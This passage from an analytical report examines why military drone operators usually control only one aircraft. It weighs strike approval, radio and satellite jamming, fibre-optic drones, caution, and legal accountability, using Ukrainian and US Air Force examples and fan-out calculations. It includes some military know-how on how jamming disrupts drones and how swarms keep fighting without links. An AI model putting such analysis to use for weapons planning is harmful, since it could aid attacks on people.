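Because the directive lets an operator select a specific group of targets, one decision can cover many attacks. An operator who spends ten minutes on each decision can make six an hour. If each decision approves an attack on a formation of 12 tanks, the limit is 72 tanks an hour. The operator could send one drone or 20 against each formation without making any more decisions.

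An approval to strike may no longer be valid when the aircraft reach the target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the approval still allows the swarm to hunt them one by one, since it may no longer be able to tell which tanks belonged to the formation. If each tank needs a separate approval, and each approval takes ten minutes, the original ten-minute decision becomes two hours of work.

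The directive's examples of a target group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security infers that "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has not explained how narrow a group must be. A weapon that searches an area and attacks whatever fits a general description would more likely count as autonomous. With such a weapon, a commander could approve the area, time and type of target once, and no operator would have to approve each attack.

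Israel's Harpy drone has used roughly this kind of approval by area since the early 1990s. It detects and attacks radar transmitters, and arguably meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon. Radars are unusually easy to approve as a class of target, because their transmissions reveal them and few civilian objects resemble an air-defence radar. A drone looking for armed men in a village has no comparably simple signal to detect. The Harpy therefore shows that approval by area can work for some targets, but it is little evidence of whether it would work for people.

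Armed forces also ask for more human approval than the technology needs. Anduril markets its Altius drones as teams under a single human operator, and they can recognize and track targets by themselves. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The operator could have many Altius drones searching at once, and how fast the operator can make decisions would limit them only when they found something. This is one executive's description of his own product, so it does not establish how units use the drones in combat.

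### Flights with little or nothing to approve

If strike approval were the main reason operators control so few aircraft, operators of unarmed drones should control more. But the unarmed Global Hawk has also flown with its own pilot and sensor operator, and many small reconnaissance drones have had two operators each. An unarmed drone's crew may do much of the same work as an armed drone's when it is watching a house that another aircraft is about to attack. But many reconnaissance flights end without a strike, and cargo flights have no target at all, so strike approval can't explain why those aircraft have their own operators.

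A different objection is that most pilots of first-person-view drones control only one aircraft because they have to steer it. A pilot who launches one at a vehicle that a reconnaissance drone has already found may need only a short exchange with a commander, or may have permission in advance to attack anything military in a certain area. The pilot can then identify the target and attack it in the same few minutes. Because this pilot has far fewer people to consult than a Reaper crew, the pilot should be able to control more aircraft if consultation were what kept the number down.

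Partial automation can take over steering while a person still chooses the target. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could follow a selected target if the link failed, but Just Security reports that operators largely piloted them by hand until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the targets, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. Because the Switchblade's operator had to steer for most of the flight, removing the approval would have saved very little time.

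Strike approval is therefore a good explanation for why operators control so few aircraft when armed drones watch people closely before attacking them, though it doesn't explain most other flights well. Approval also depends on a working video link. If the link fails, the commander can't see the target to approve the strike, and none of the eight steps can continue until the operator recovers the video.

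## Jamming and lost links

A hill or a faulty antenna can break a video link, but an enemy can also break it on purpose. Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio links and satellite navigation. An operator can look away from a drone only while its automation works, and much of that automation depends on signals an enemy can attack. Most of the experiments included no such attacks. Some of the simulated drones in the FleetScape study lost satellite positioning, but they stopped in mid-air and waited for the pilot. A real drone that did this above an enemy trench would be an easy target.

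### How each attack affects a drone

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a drone's receiver uses, and it works when the noise reaches the receiver stronger than the operator's signal. Jamming gets easier as an attack drone flies away from its operator and towards the jammer. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so if the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the noise is 100 times stronger than the commands. The drone sends video back to a separate receiver beside the crew, so a pilot can lose either the controls or the picture without losing both.

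Navigation signals come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up and are very weak when they arrive, so a small jammer can drown them out. An enemy can also transmit false signals. The drone's receiver then calculates the wrong position without reporting a fault, and the operator's map shows the drone on course. Radio direction-finding locates the drone or its crew from their own transmissions, without interfering with them.

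| Attack | What happens | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | The drone stops responding, then circles, lands, flies home or crashes | Wait time rises, because even a free operator can't help |
| Jamming the video link | The pilot has a broken picture or none | Interaction time rises, and so does wait time if the picture disappears |
| Jamming satellite navigation | The drone drifts or can't follow its route | Neglect time falls, and interaction time rises if the pilot has to steer by landmarks |
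| Sending false satellite signals | The drone leaves its route while the map shows it on course | Neglect time falls, and wait time rises because the operator doesn't notice |
| Radio direction-finding | The crew stops transmitting or moves to avoid an attack | Wait time rises for all the crew's drones |

Moderate changes in all three of these times can remove most of an operator's capacity. Suppose jamming cuts the unattended flight time in the running example from 600 seconds to 200, steering by hand doubles the time the operator spends helping each drone to 120 seconds, and each drone waits 60 seconds for that help. Fan-out then falls from 11 to 200/(120 + 60) + 1, or about 2.

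A complete loss of the link is a weaker reason to add operators, because a second operator would have no link either. Extra operators help only when they can do something about the problem, such as changing frequency, making the aircraft climb to recover the signal, or steering with poor video.

### Ten drones in trouble at once

Fan-out models assume that vehicles need help at different times. Suppose ten drones each need one minute of help in every twenty. The operator is busy half the time, and the original equation gives a limit of 19/1 + 1 = 20 drones, so ten seems manageable. If the drones need help at random and independently, a textbook queueing calculation gives an average wait of 41 seconds. In a year of non-stop flying, all ten would need help at once for a total of about ten seconds.

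A jammer can put all ten drones in trouble at the same time. The operator helps the first drone immediately, the second waits one minute, and the last waits nine. The average wait is four and a half minutes, more than six times the average when drones run into trouble independently. If this happens once a day, the operator's average workload hardly changes, so a planner who looks only at average workload will miss the problem.

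The number of drones an operator can save in such an attack depends on how long each one can wait:

Drones per operator = longest tolerable wait ÷ interaction time + 1

If a jammed drone survives for three minutes and needs one minute of help, the operator can save four of the ten. If help takes three minutes because the operator has to fly the drone out by hand, the operator can save two. If no drone can wait at all, each needs its own operator. The formula resembles the original fan-out equation but does not include neglect time. An autopilot that doubles the time a drone can fly alone when there is no jamming makes no difference here unless it also works under jamming.

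Jamming is the strongest argument for assigning few drones to each operator in a contested area. An army that staffs for the worst few minutes of a mission will have operators with little to do for the rest of it. Pooling operators also helps less than usual, because the colleagues who would normally take over drones waiting for attention may be dealing with the same jammer.

Drones that depend on shared equipment can fail together even when no one is jamming them. At Fort Campbell, every restart of the network meant restarting all the vehicles. In Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones*, Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian electronic warfare company Kvertus, describes Russian Shahed attack drones that relay data to and from their operator along a chain. If one crashes, those beyond it may also lose contact.

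### Losses to jamming in Ukraine

Reliable counts of drones lost to jamming are hard to find, partly because crews often don't know why they lost one. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, interviewed a trainer from Typhoon, a drone unit in Ukraine's National Guard. He described pilots losing control ten minutes into a flight. His team then studies the frequencies, altitude and route, and looks for patterns over many flights.

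Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. That range covers every cause of failure, so the share lost to jamming alone must be lower. At those rates, crews have to launch an average of 2.5 to 5 drones for each one that arrives.

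Crews can often find frequencies that still work. Molloy reports that in 2023 these drones mainly used bands around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 their frequencies ranged from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200, and neither side had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front. The Typhoon trainer looks for gaps in Russian jamming and tells pilots which frequencies to use. He says a new pilot needs at least three months to reach beginner level, whereas Drake's commentary for RUSI gives three to four weeks. He says pilots also need some engineering knowledge to repair their drones in the field.

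Jamming can also add aircraft to a mission. One soldier told Molloy that his unit often sends a drone ahead of the others to find and destroy the jamming station. Both armies also fly drones as relays to extend their radio links. Each extra drone presumably needs an operator, so jamming can raise the number of people per target even if the number of drones per pilot stays the same.

### Fibre-optic control

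A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. A Ukrainian drone operator told The War Zone that the crew also works in radio silence, which hides it from the enemy's passive sensors.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, first documented a Russian fiber-optic drone on 7 March 2024, according to Molloy. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* dates their first large-scale use to August 2024, when Russia used them to attack Ukrainian supply routes in its Kursk region.

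Ukraine was slower to adopt fibre-optic drones in large numbers. A Ukrainian analyst estimates in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that they made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front in January. The military received 374,000 of them through the Defense Procurement Agency's contracts in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*. That is about 16 percent of the 2.4 million drones a year implied by Molloy's monthly average, which roughly fits the analyst's estimate. By April, deliveries in 2026 had exceeded 92 percent of the 2025 total.

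Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models now account for 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

This shift to fibre is good evidence that jamming is a serious problem, because fibre has drawbacks of its own. The spool needs a larger frame, motors and battery, and Kyiv Independent reports that the resulting drone is slower, less manoeuvrable and easier to shoot down. The used cable also shines in the sun and leaves a visible trail. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, a summary of a Financial Times report, says that the price of high-quality fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre. The cable for a 30-kilometre flight can cost nearly $1,000, and some manufacturers are going back to wireless control. DroneXL (2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that added a radio backup for large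 fibre-optic drones, because a break in the cable ends control and a loop can cut off the video.

Jamming does not seem to be the main reason for having one pilot per drone. If it were, fibre-optic crews should be able to fly several drones each, but there is little sign that they do, or that fibre has made crews smaller. RSI Europe, a drone manufacturer, describes a first-person-view crew in which a navigator watches the video and guides the pilot. A cable replaces neither person. Fibre can also give crews more to carry. In UNIAN's *В Україні вперше впроваджують наземну станцію для оптоволоконних дронів*, Ukraine's defence minister says that operators take three to five different ground stations to their positions because manufacturers' systems are incompatible. The ministry is testing a standard station to replace them.

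The National Guard's commander also reports growth in Interfax-Ukraine's *Майже половина вражених дронами ворожих цілей знищується*, saying that the number of drone crews has risen by 66 percent since the start of 2026. He doesn't say how many drones each crew flies at once, so this growth may reflect a larger drone force rather than a fixed ratio of drones to crews.

Fibre hasn't changed the ratio, probably because the pilot still steers by hand. Neglect time stays close to zero however good the picture is. Fibre is an imperfect test of jamming's effect, because the cable protects the link to the pilot but not satellite navigation. A jammer can still stop a cheap autopilot from following a planned route, so jamming may be one reason pilots steer by hand.

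One use of fibre-optic drones could allow each operator to control more aircraft. Both the Russian and Ukrainian versions can land beside a road and wait for a vehicle. Molloy's interviewees call these "sleeping" or "ambush" drones. A parked drone needs no steering, so one operator could probably look after several if software monitored the camera feeds and sent alerts. The operator would still have to fly each attack by hand, and would struggle to attack two vehicles that arrived at the same time on different roads.

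### Network overload in early swarms

Swarms depend on links between the drones as well as links to an operator. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, reports that drones using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* repeats the claim. Both took it from a Wall Street Journal article of 2 September 2025 (dated from a University of Michigan listing, 2025), so they count as one source. Neither report gives the size of the swarm or the effect of the overload on its mission.

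The claim is plausible because message traffic can grow much faster than the number of drones. If each drone sends a separate report to every other drone, three drones exchange six reports per update. Eight drones, the largest group that Cherevko mentions in combat, exchange 56, and the 25 in Swarmer's tests exchange 600. Better software can avoid most of this growth, for example by having each drone send one report that all the others can receive, so that 25 drones need only 25 reports. According to RUSI, commanders once dismissed the idea of launching several drones together from uncrewed vehicles because they thought signal collisions would make it too difficult, but software that manages those signals has since changed this.

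The overload was a fault in the swarm's own communications, so it is not evidence about jamming, and it doesn't establish how many drones one person could have supervised with a working network. Cherevko reports that Swarmer's drones are less vulnerable to jamming because they coordinate over short distances, where their signals are harder to drown out.

### Jamming as a reason for more autonomy

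Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to build drones that need less attention. A drone that can navigate without satellites and carry on without a link has a long neglect time, so one person could supervise more of them. If eight of the ten jammed drones in the example could leave the area on their own, the operator would have two to help, and the last one would wait one minute instead of nine.

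High losses strengthen this argument. If only one drone in five reaches its target, a crew that flies them one at a time may need five flights to hit it. An operator who could send all five together would save a lot of time.

The effect of autonomy on fan-out depends on which part of the flight it covers. Molloy describes first-person-view drones with software that takes over near the target, where jamming is often worst. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes and the software flies the last one. The pilot is busy for the other nine, so fan-out is 1/9 + 1, or about 1.1. If the software instead flies the first eight minutes and the pilot only chooses the target and attacks, fan-out is 8/2 + 1 = 5. Software for the final approach can therefore prevent jamming from stopping many attacks while barely changing fan-out.

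DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme tested groups of drones at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2018. A mission commander gave objectives to up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. The aircraft divided the work, searched for targets and carried out mock attacks, including in scenarios without communications or GPS. When they lost contact with the commander, they continued with their existing plan.

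The trial is an early demonstration that a mission can continue after a link is lost, without a pilot for each aircraft. But at least four-fifths of the largest possible fleet was simulated, and so were the air defences. It is also doubtful whether the commander still controlled the aircraft after losing contact, since they were acting on earlier orders and the commander could not have called off an attack if a school bus had arrived. In a mission like that, the number of drones per person depends on how much a commander is willing to decide in advance.

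Similar capabilities have reached the war in Ukraine slowly. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones could perform some pre-programmed tasks but lacked the reasoning to adapt to the battlefield without people. Filimonov says that no mass-produced drone that could find and strike targets without an operator appeared that year. He sells jammers, which could not break the operator link of a drone that flies without one, but he also expects such drones to create demand for new sensors, so it is hard to say which way his interests might bias him.

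The evidence from 2026 is stronger. Channel 24's *За переломом у війні на користь України стоять дрони нового покоління*, relaying Bloomberg, describes Ukrainian drones that resist jamming and can find and strike fuel depots, ammunition stores and command posts up to 150 kilometres beyond the front. In October, RBC-Ukraine's *Нацгвардія отримає дві моделі дронів з навігацією на основі ШІ* (2026) reported that the National Guard would receive two drone models with AI-based navigation. Neither report gives the number of drones one person supervises or how often the navigation fails. Channel 24's drones also have access to Starlink satellite internet, so the report does not establish how well they fly without a link.

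### Low ratios without much jamming

Jamming can't explain the ratios over Iraq and Afghanistan. The US Air Force flew Predators and Reapers there for years against insurgents who had little ability to jam them, and it still normally put two people at the controls of each aircraft. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that militants in Iraq had used cheap software to record unencrypted video from Predators. US officials said there was no evidence that the militants could take control of the aircraft or interfere with their flights.

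If jamming had been the main obstacle, the Air Force could have eased its crew shortage by having each crew fly several aircraft over Afghanistan, then returned to one aircraft per crew for a war against Russia or China.

Jamming better explains why operators control so few small drones near the front in Ukraine, where it shortens the time a drone can fly unattended and can disrupt a whole group at once. Even there, pilots of fibre-optic drones, which radio jamming doesn't affect, still steer one at a time. A force that has never faced heavy jamming might also assign few drones to each operator in case it does, but the number would then depend on how cautious its commanders are.

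## Caution and accountability in military organizations

Commanders may assign few drones to each operator even when one person could handle more. They have to explain a lost aircraft or a mistaken killing to superiors and perhaps to a court, but they rarely have to justify the extra salaries of a full crew for every aircraft. If that difference shapes staffing, each crew could still be flying only one aircraft long after engineers have dealt with jamming and the limits on operators' attention.

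An air force may limit how many drones one operator controls because it fears losing an expensive aircraft, or because it wants an identifiable person to answer for every death. It may also still train, test and buy aircraft the way it did when they all had crews. Each explanation needs its own evidence, because one can apply without the others. For example, an air force need not fear losing a very cheap drone, but the drone can still kill a bystander, and someone may have to answer for that.

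### The price of a lost aircraft

Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the loss of one Predator and its missile in October 2009 at about $3.8 million. Whether each aircraft should have its own crew depends partly on what the crew costs. Suppose an orbit has ten two-person crews, and having each crew fly two aircraft would free ten people who cost $200,000 a year each. That would save the force $2 million a year. The table gives the number of extra crashes that would cancel the saving.

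| Value of each aircraft | Extra losses that cancel the saving |
|---|---|
| $30 million | One every 15 years |
| $3.8 million | One every 1.9 years |
| $1,000 | 2,000 a year |

Only the $3.8 million is a documented figure, and a unit with $1,000 drones would not staff an orbit this way. But the comparison shows why the owner of an expensive aircraft would want strong proof that sharing a crew is safe, since one additional crash in 15 years would cancel the whole benefit.

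Air forces accept the loss of large drones when they think the mission is worth it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Highlights the Value of Unmanned Aircraft* reports that Iranian air defences destroyed Reapers during Operation Epic Fury. The Reaper is neither stealthy nor fast, so commanders presumably expected some losses. A commander could accept the risk of losing a Reaper to air defences but not the risk of losing one because its crew was busy with another.

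### Three crashes with one aircraft per crew

Accident reports suggest that a single drone can already overload a crew. On 3 October 2009, insurgents attacked American and Afghan troops at two remote outposts, and the Air Force sent a Predator to support them. A second crew took over the aircraft on the way. According to the Air Force investigation, both crews felt great urgency, and the Predator flew into the ground about 13 minutes after the handover. The Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* attributes the crash to "channelized attention" by both pilots, meaning they focused so tightly on one thing that they lost track of everything else.

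Two Predators crashed in early 2016 after problems with their links. On 2 February, a crew failed to follow the checklist for losing the signal from the aircraft and sent commands that put it into a spin. U.S. Air Force investigators found that a weak turbocharger contributed by distracting the launch and recovery crew. On 8 March, another crew lost contact and quickly regained control without realizing it, according to Air Force Times' *Signal loss and confusion over presence of instructor pilot* (2017). They didn't reset the controls to keep the aircraft flying, and it descended into the ground. An instructor pilot who was not on the schedule also distracted them.

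Accidents in which a crew lost the only aircraft it was flying make it look reckless to give a crew three more. But these accidents are poor evidence that more people make a flight safer, because the 2009 crash involved two crews and the March 2016 accident happened with an instructor present in addition to the crew.

Better automation might have helped more than extra people. The Defense Science Board listed automatic return to base after a lost link among the proven functions that the Pentagon underused. A crew whose four aircraft could all fly themselves home might have fewer accidents from lost links than a crew flying one aircraft by hand. We can't tell from three crashes, because none involved a crew flying several aircraft.

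### Official reasons for keeping crews large

The Defense Science Board's 2012 report also gives the most direct official explanation for low ratios of aircraft to operators. The board found that most uncrewed systems needed at least two people per vehicle, one to operate it and one to watch the incoming data or protect the operator. It said the right ratio depended partly on the consequences of failure. One operator had controlled four combat aircraft in normal conditions in a DARPA programme, but the programme had not tested what happened when aircraft failed or the situation suddenly changed.

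The board contrasted drone operators with air traffic controllers. A controller can handle many planes at once, but when an airliner has engine trouble, its own pilots deal with it. A drone has nobody aboard, and the armed forces expect its operator to act as the pilot in command of every aircraft. The operator may have to switch immediately from watching dots on a screen to flying a damaged aircraft whose condition is unclear.

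The board thought that one operator could manage several vehicles if software took over tasks such as take-off, landing and following a route, while a person still decided whether to release weapons. It objected to sharing an operator before anyone had designed and tested the system for failures.

The Air Force has warned that low crew ratios, meaning too few crews to share an orbit's shifts, harm flight safety. That warning is not about how many aircraft one crew flies at once, so it is not a second official reason for keeping that number low.

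The Air Force then ignored its own warning and operated below its crew ratio. GAO also found that, in seven drone units, an average of only 35 percent of pilots had completed training for all their required missions. Those units may not be typical, but an organization that put caution first would hardly have accepted either the crew shortage or the training gap. The training gap is also a good reason not to give those pilots a second aircraft.

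Neither the board's explanation nor the Air Force's warning mentions the need for someone to be accountable for a death, so this motive is an inference.

### The accountability argument

The argument for limiting the ratio has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people answerable for a death only if they could have known what was about to happen and could have prevented it.
2. The more aircraft a person controls, the less that person knows about each one and can do about it.
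3. Beyond some number of aircraft, the operator is therefore no longer fairly answerable for what each one does.
4. An armed force should always have someone who is fairly answerable for a death it causes.
5. It must therefore keep the number of aircraft per operator below that point.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, applies the doctrine to military commanders who knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. A commander therefore cannot escape blame by refusing to look. By analogy, a commander who gives an operator more armed drones than anyone could watch would remain answerable for the result. The doctrine itself does not cover drone malfunctions, because it applies only to crimes committed by people.

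People sometimes take the blame for things they could barely control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft for about four minutes until it hit the Atlantic. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, and she argues that this responsibility did not change as software and its designers took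 over much of the control.

An operator with 20 armed drones could also be blamed for a mistake they had little chance to prevent. Suppose the operator gets ten seconds' warning that one drone has mistaken a bus for a military truck. The force could still name the operator as the person responsible for all 20, and the public would have someone to blame. Requiring an identifiable person to be responsible therefore doesn't limit how many drones each operator controls, unless the force also cares whether the blame is fair.

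Elish studied only a few well-known civilian accidents, and she looked at public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She also includes a case in which the press blamed a computer fault instead of the operators, after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Her work is a good reason to worry about how an armed force would treat an overloaded operator, but it can't show how often operators would take the blame.

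The claim that knowledge falls as the fleet grows has better support. Pilots in the FleetScape study knew less about the state of their drones with ten than with five. But accountability depends mostly on how much the operator knows about the aircraft that is about to fire. An operator could spend ten minutes studying one target while nine other drones circled with their weapons locked, and would then know as much about that strike as a pilot with one aircraft. The argument therefore supports a limit on how many attacks happen at once, and that limit may be far lower than the number of drones in the air.

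A low ratio of aircraft to operators doesn't guarantee clear responsibility. A Reaper strike can involve a pilot, a sensor operator, analysts, a lawyer and a commander. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who should answer for it. Adding crew members gives each person less to watch but can make this problem worse.

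### Making the commander answerable

Artillery suggests that someone other than the operator can be accountable, contrary to another assumption in the argument. Nobody steers an ordinary shell after it leaves the gun, and no army assigns an operator to each one. The officer who orders the fire is accountable for the choice of target, weapon and time.

The law of war supports this view. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to check a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander who sends 30 drones against an airfield, and sets the area, the time and the kind of target, could be held responsible for all 30 attacks, whether one operator or 30 supervised the flights.

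US policy already accepts something similar in defence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it allows Phalanx, an automated ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, to be used against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The magazine asks whether commanders could satisfy the policy by setting the parameters of an offensive mission, or whether a person has to contribute within a certain time of the attack.

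The main weakness of the comparison with artillery is that a drone may attack long after the commander's order. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each hour that civilians will enter the target area. The chance that they arrive between the order and the strike is less than 0.1 percent for a shell that lands after one minute, but 26 percent for a drone that searches for six hours before attacking. The commander's original decision therefore justifies the shell's strike much better than the drone's.

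The same protocol requires a force to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. An operator can often recall a drone, unlike a shell, so a force that could have kept watching and chose not to has a weaker excuse for a mistaken strike than a gun crew would.

These objections support limits on how long a drone may search, how large an area it may cover and what it may attack, but not any particular limit on the number of drones per person. One drone searching a village for a fighter all afternoon could be harder to answer for than 30 drones attacking a radar within five minutes.

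Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system has to respond to the reasons people would have for acting or holding back, and at least one person who designs or uses it has to understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects. Neither condition specifies how many aircraft one operator may control, and the person who understands the system could be a commander rather than the operator.

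However, there does have to be a person who can fairly answer for the attacks. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that the trade-offs of adding autonomy to a mission were poorly understood and could have consequences that commanders did not intend. A commander who doesn't know how often the software mistakes a bus for a truck can't fairly answer for 30 attacks, any more than an overloaded operator can. The accountability argument is therefore strongest for new systems whose failures nobody understands yet, and for drones that hunt people among civilians.

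### Habits in training, testing and buying

Some low ratios may persist because armed forces built their procedures around one crew per aircraft. Training shows how much the services' own choices matter. The Defense Science Board reported that in 2012 the Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member, while the Army took three for the same position.

GAO reports that in March 2016, pilots on temporary assignment from crewed aircraft filled 37 percent of the Air Force's drone pilot posts. They had learned to fly with a pilot in command for every aircraft, and they may have expected the same for drones. But the Air Force was borrowing them because it was short of drone pilots, so their presence is weak evidence that it wanted to keep a separate pilot in command for each aircraft.

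One aircraft per crew is also easier to test. The board said that testers were used to scripted trials, in which they compare each response with a written specification, and that this method works poorly for software that makes its own decisions. Adding aircraft would make the problem worse. If one aircraft can be in five conditions, such as normal flight or lost link, a tester has five cases to check, but four aircraft under one operator have 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. Testers could skip many of these, but not the ones in which several aircraft need help at the same time.

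A later Defense Science Board report, quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), noted that weapons that choose their own targets face a much more rigorous review. This gives a programme manager who wants quick approval a reason to leave more decisions to operators, who can then handle fewer aircraft.

Buying practices can delay a change even when everyone wants it. In 2012 the Pentagon's milestones for new drones focused on hardware, and developers often treated the control software as an afterthought. Contractors owned much of that software, so if the Air Force wanted a console that could control four aircraft, it might have to pay the original manufacturer for the upgrade. The board recommended buying the software separately from the aircraft so that other companies could improve it.

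Open hostility to drones is a less convincing explanation, because a service that disliked drones would have little reason to give them large crews. Officers were discussing the subject in 2013, when the Air & Space Power Journal, a professional journal of the US Air Force, published one article on the "remote aviation culture debate" and another on a "glass ceiling" for remotely piloted aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Study Urges USAF Advance Use of Robotics* quotes an outside study which said that parts of the military still resisted uncrewed systems in traditional combat roles. Such resistance could explain slow investment in better controls, which the study urged the Air Force to develop.

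### Caution with cheap drones

Most cheap drones in Ukraine still have one operator each. Manual steering explains this better than caution does, because a force that uses thousands of drones a month has little reason to protect each one with its own operator. If fear of losing aircraft were the main cause of low aircraft-to-operator ratios, operators should have begun controlling several cheap drones at once before they did so with expensive ones.

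The accountability argument applies to cheap drones too, because a $1,000 drone can kill the wrong person as easily as a Reaper can. The pilot of a first-person-view drone usually picks the target and steers the drone into it, so someone knew what was happening and could have turned away. If software picked the targets for ten such drones at once, the force would have to find another person who could fairly answer for the result. This would be easier for attacks on vehicles on an empty road than for attacks in a town.

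Concerns about losing an expensive aircraft or killing someone mostly do not apply to cheap, unarmed drones. Yet the Defense Science Board did not limit its finding of at least two people per vehicle to armed or expensive systems, so habit, poor software or the work of monitoring incoming data may also keep staffing high.

### Whether caution is a separate cause

Much of the caution looks like a reasonable response to missing evidence. When a number of independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To show that sharing a crew causes fewer than one loss per 1,000 flights, a force would therefore need about 3,000 flights without such a loss. The experiment by Cummings and Mitchell had 24 sessions. Even if all 24 had been free of failures, the results would be compatible with a failure rate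 of nearly 12 percent.

A commander who refuses to rely on such experimental results is responding to the limits of operators' attention and the unknown reliability of the software. Counting this caution as a separate cause of the gap between experiments and practice would therefore partly count those two causes twice.

But caution can outlast the reasons for it, because a force can collect 3,000 flights' worth of evidence only by letting crews fly several aircraft, which a cautious force won't allow. Caution itself then keeps the ratio low, even if the software has improved. A force could collect the evidence by having each crew fly several unarmed drones over open sea, where a crash would destroy an aircraft but probably kill no one.

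## Cases that separate the explanations

Caution, overloaded pilots, jammed links and slow strike approvals would each lead a force to give every aircraft its own crew, so the ratio of aircraft to crews isn't enough to identify the cause. Cases where one cause is weak or absent help separate them, because the ratio should be higher there if that cause was holding it down.

| Explanation | Where its cause is weak | What should happen there |
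|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Each aircraft can fly for a long time without help | One operator controls several, until two need help at once |
| Experiments left out hard work | The real job is as simple as the experiment, such as flying a planned route | The ratio approaches the experimental figures |
| Support work | Software takes over launching, repairs or image analysis | Total staff falls, but each crew still flies one aircraft |
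| Strike approval | Aircraft carry no weapons or rarely fire them | One operator controls several, and fewer when strikes become common |
| Jamming | The enemy has no jammers, or the drones can navigate without satellites | One operator controls several |
| Caution | Aircraft are cheap and people are scarce | Operators share cheap drones before they share expensive ones |

Few real cases remove only one cause. Cargo drones carry no weapons, need little steering and are often cheap, so a higher ratio of aircraft to operators on cargo flights would fit at least four rows of the table. The most useful cases are ones where the explanations predict different ratios, such as an armed drone that flies a long way before it attacks.

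### One pilot, four Predators

The US Air Force began testing multi-aircraft control in 2005. The Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes flights over southern Nevada that September, in which one pilot controlled two Predators on the first two days and four on the next two days.

*Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that the system became operational in March 2006 and had flown over Iraq by July. Pilots were learning to use it on live missions. They had worked up to flying three aircraft at once and were due to reach four by January 2007, though it is unclear how often anyone flew four in combat.

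The pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew near stationary targets. Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people at the controls instead of eight, still more than one person per aircraft. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, then a senior acquisition officer, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine that sensor operators could handle simple jobs such as watching a site, and that the pilot could take over for an air strike. At the time, the Air Force had one such console, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

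This arrangement works as long as only one aircraft needs the pilot at a time. Suppose each of the four needs the pilot's full attention 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will then need it at once about 5 percent of the time. If each needs it 25 percent of the time, that share rises to about 26 percent.

By May 2009 one crew per aircraft was the normal arrangement, and it may always have been. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said that the service flew one Predator with one crew from one ground station, and called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews (2009), which relayed an Air Force Times article. *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on a briefing about the service's 2009 plan for drones, described multi-aircraft control as still being tested at Creech. The system had only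 one console in its early years, so it probably never spread far enough for the Air Force to abandon it.

### Why multi-aircraft control did not spread

None of these accounts gives an official reason, so the causes have to be inferred. The best evidence for an attention limit is a computer model from the Air Force Institute of Technology. In *Modeling Pilot Workload for Multi-Aircraft Control of an Unmanned Aircraft System*, Colombi (2011) simulated a pilot's tasks with one to four aircraft, using task times from interviews with pilots and other experts.

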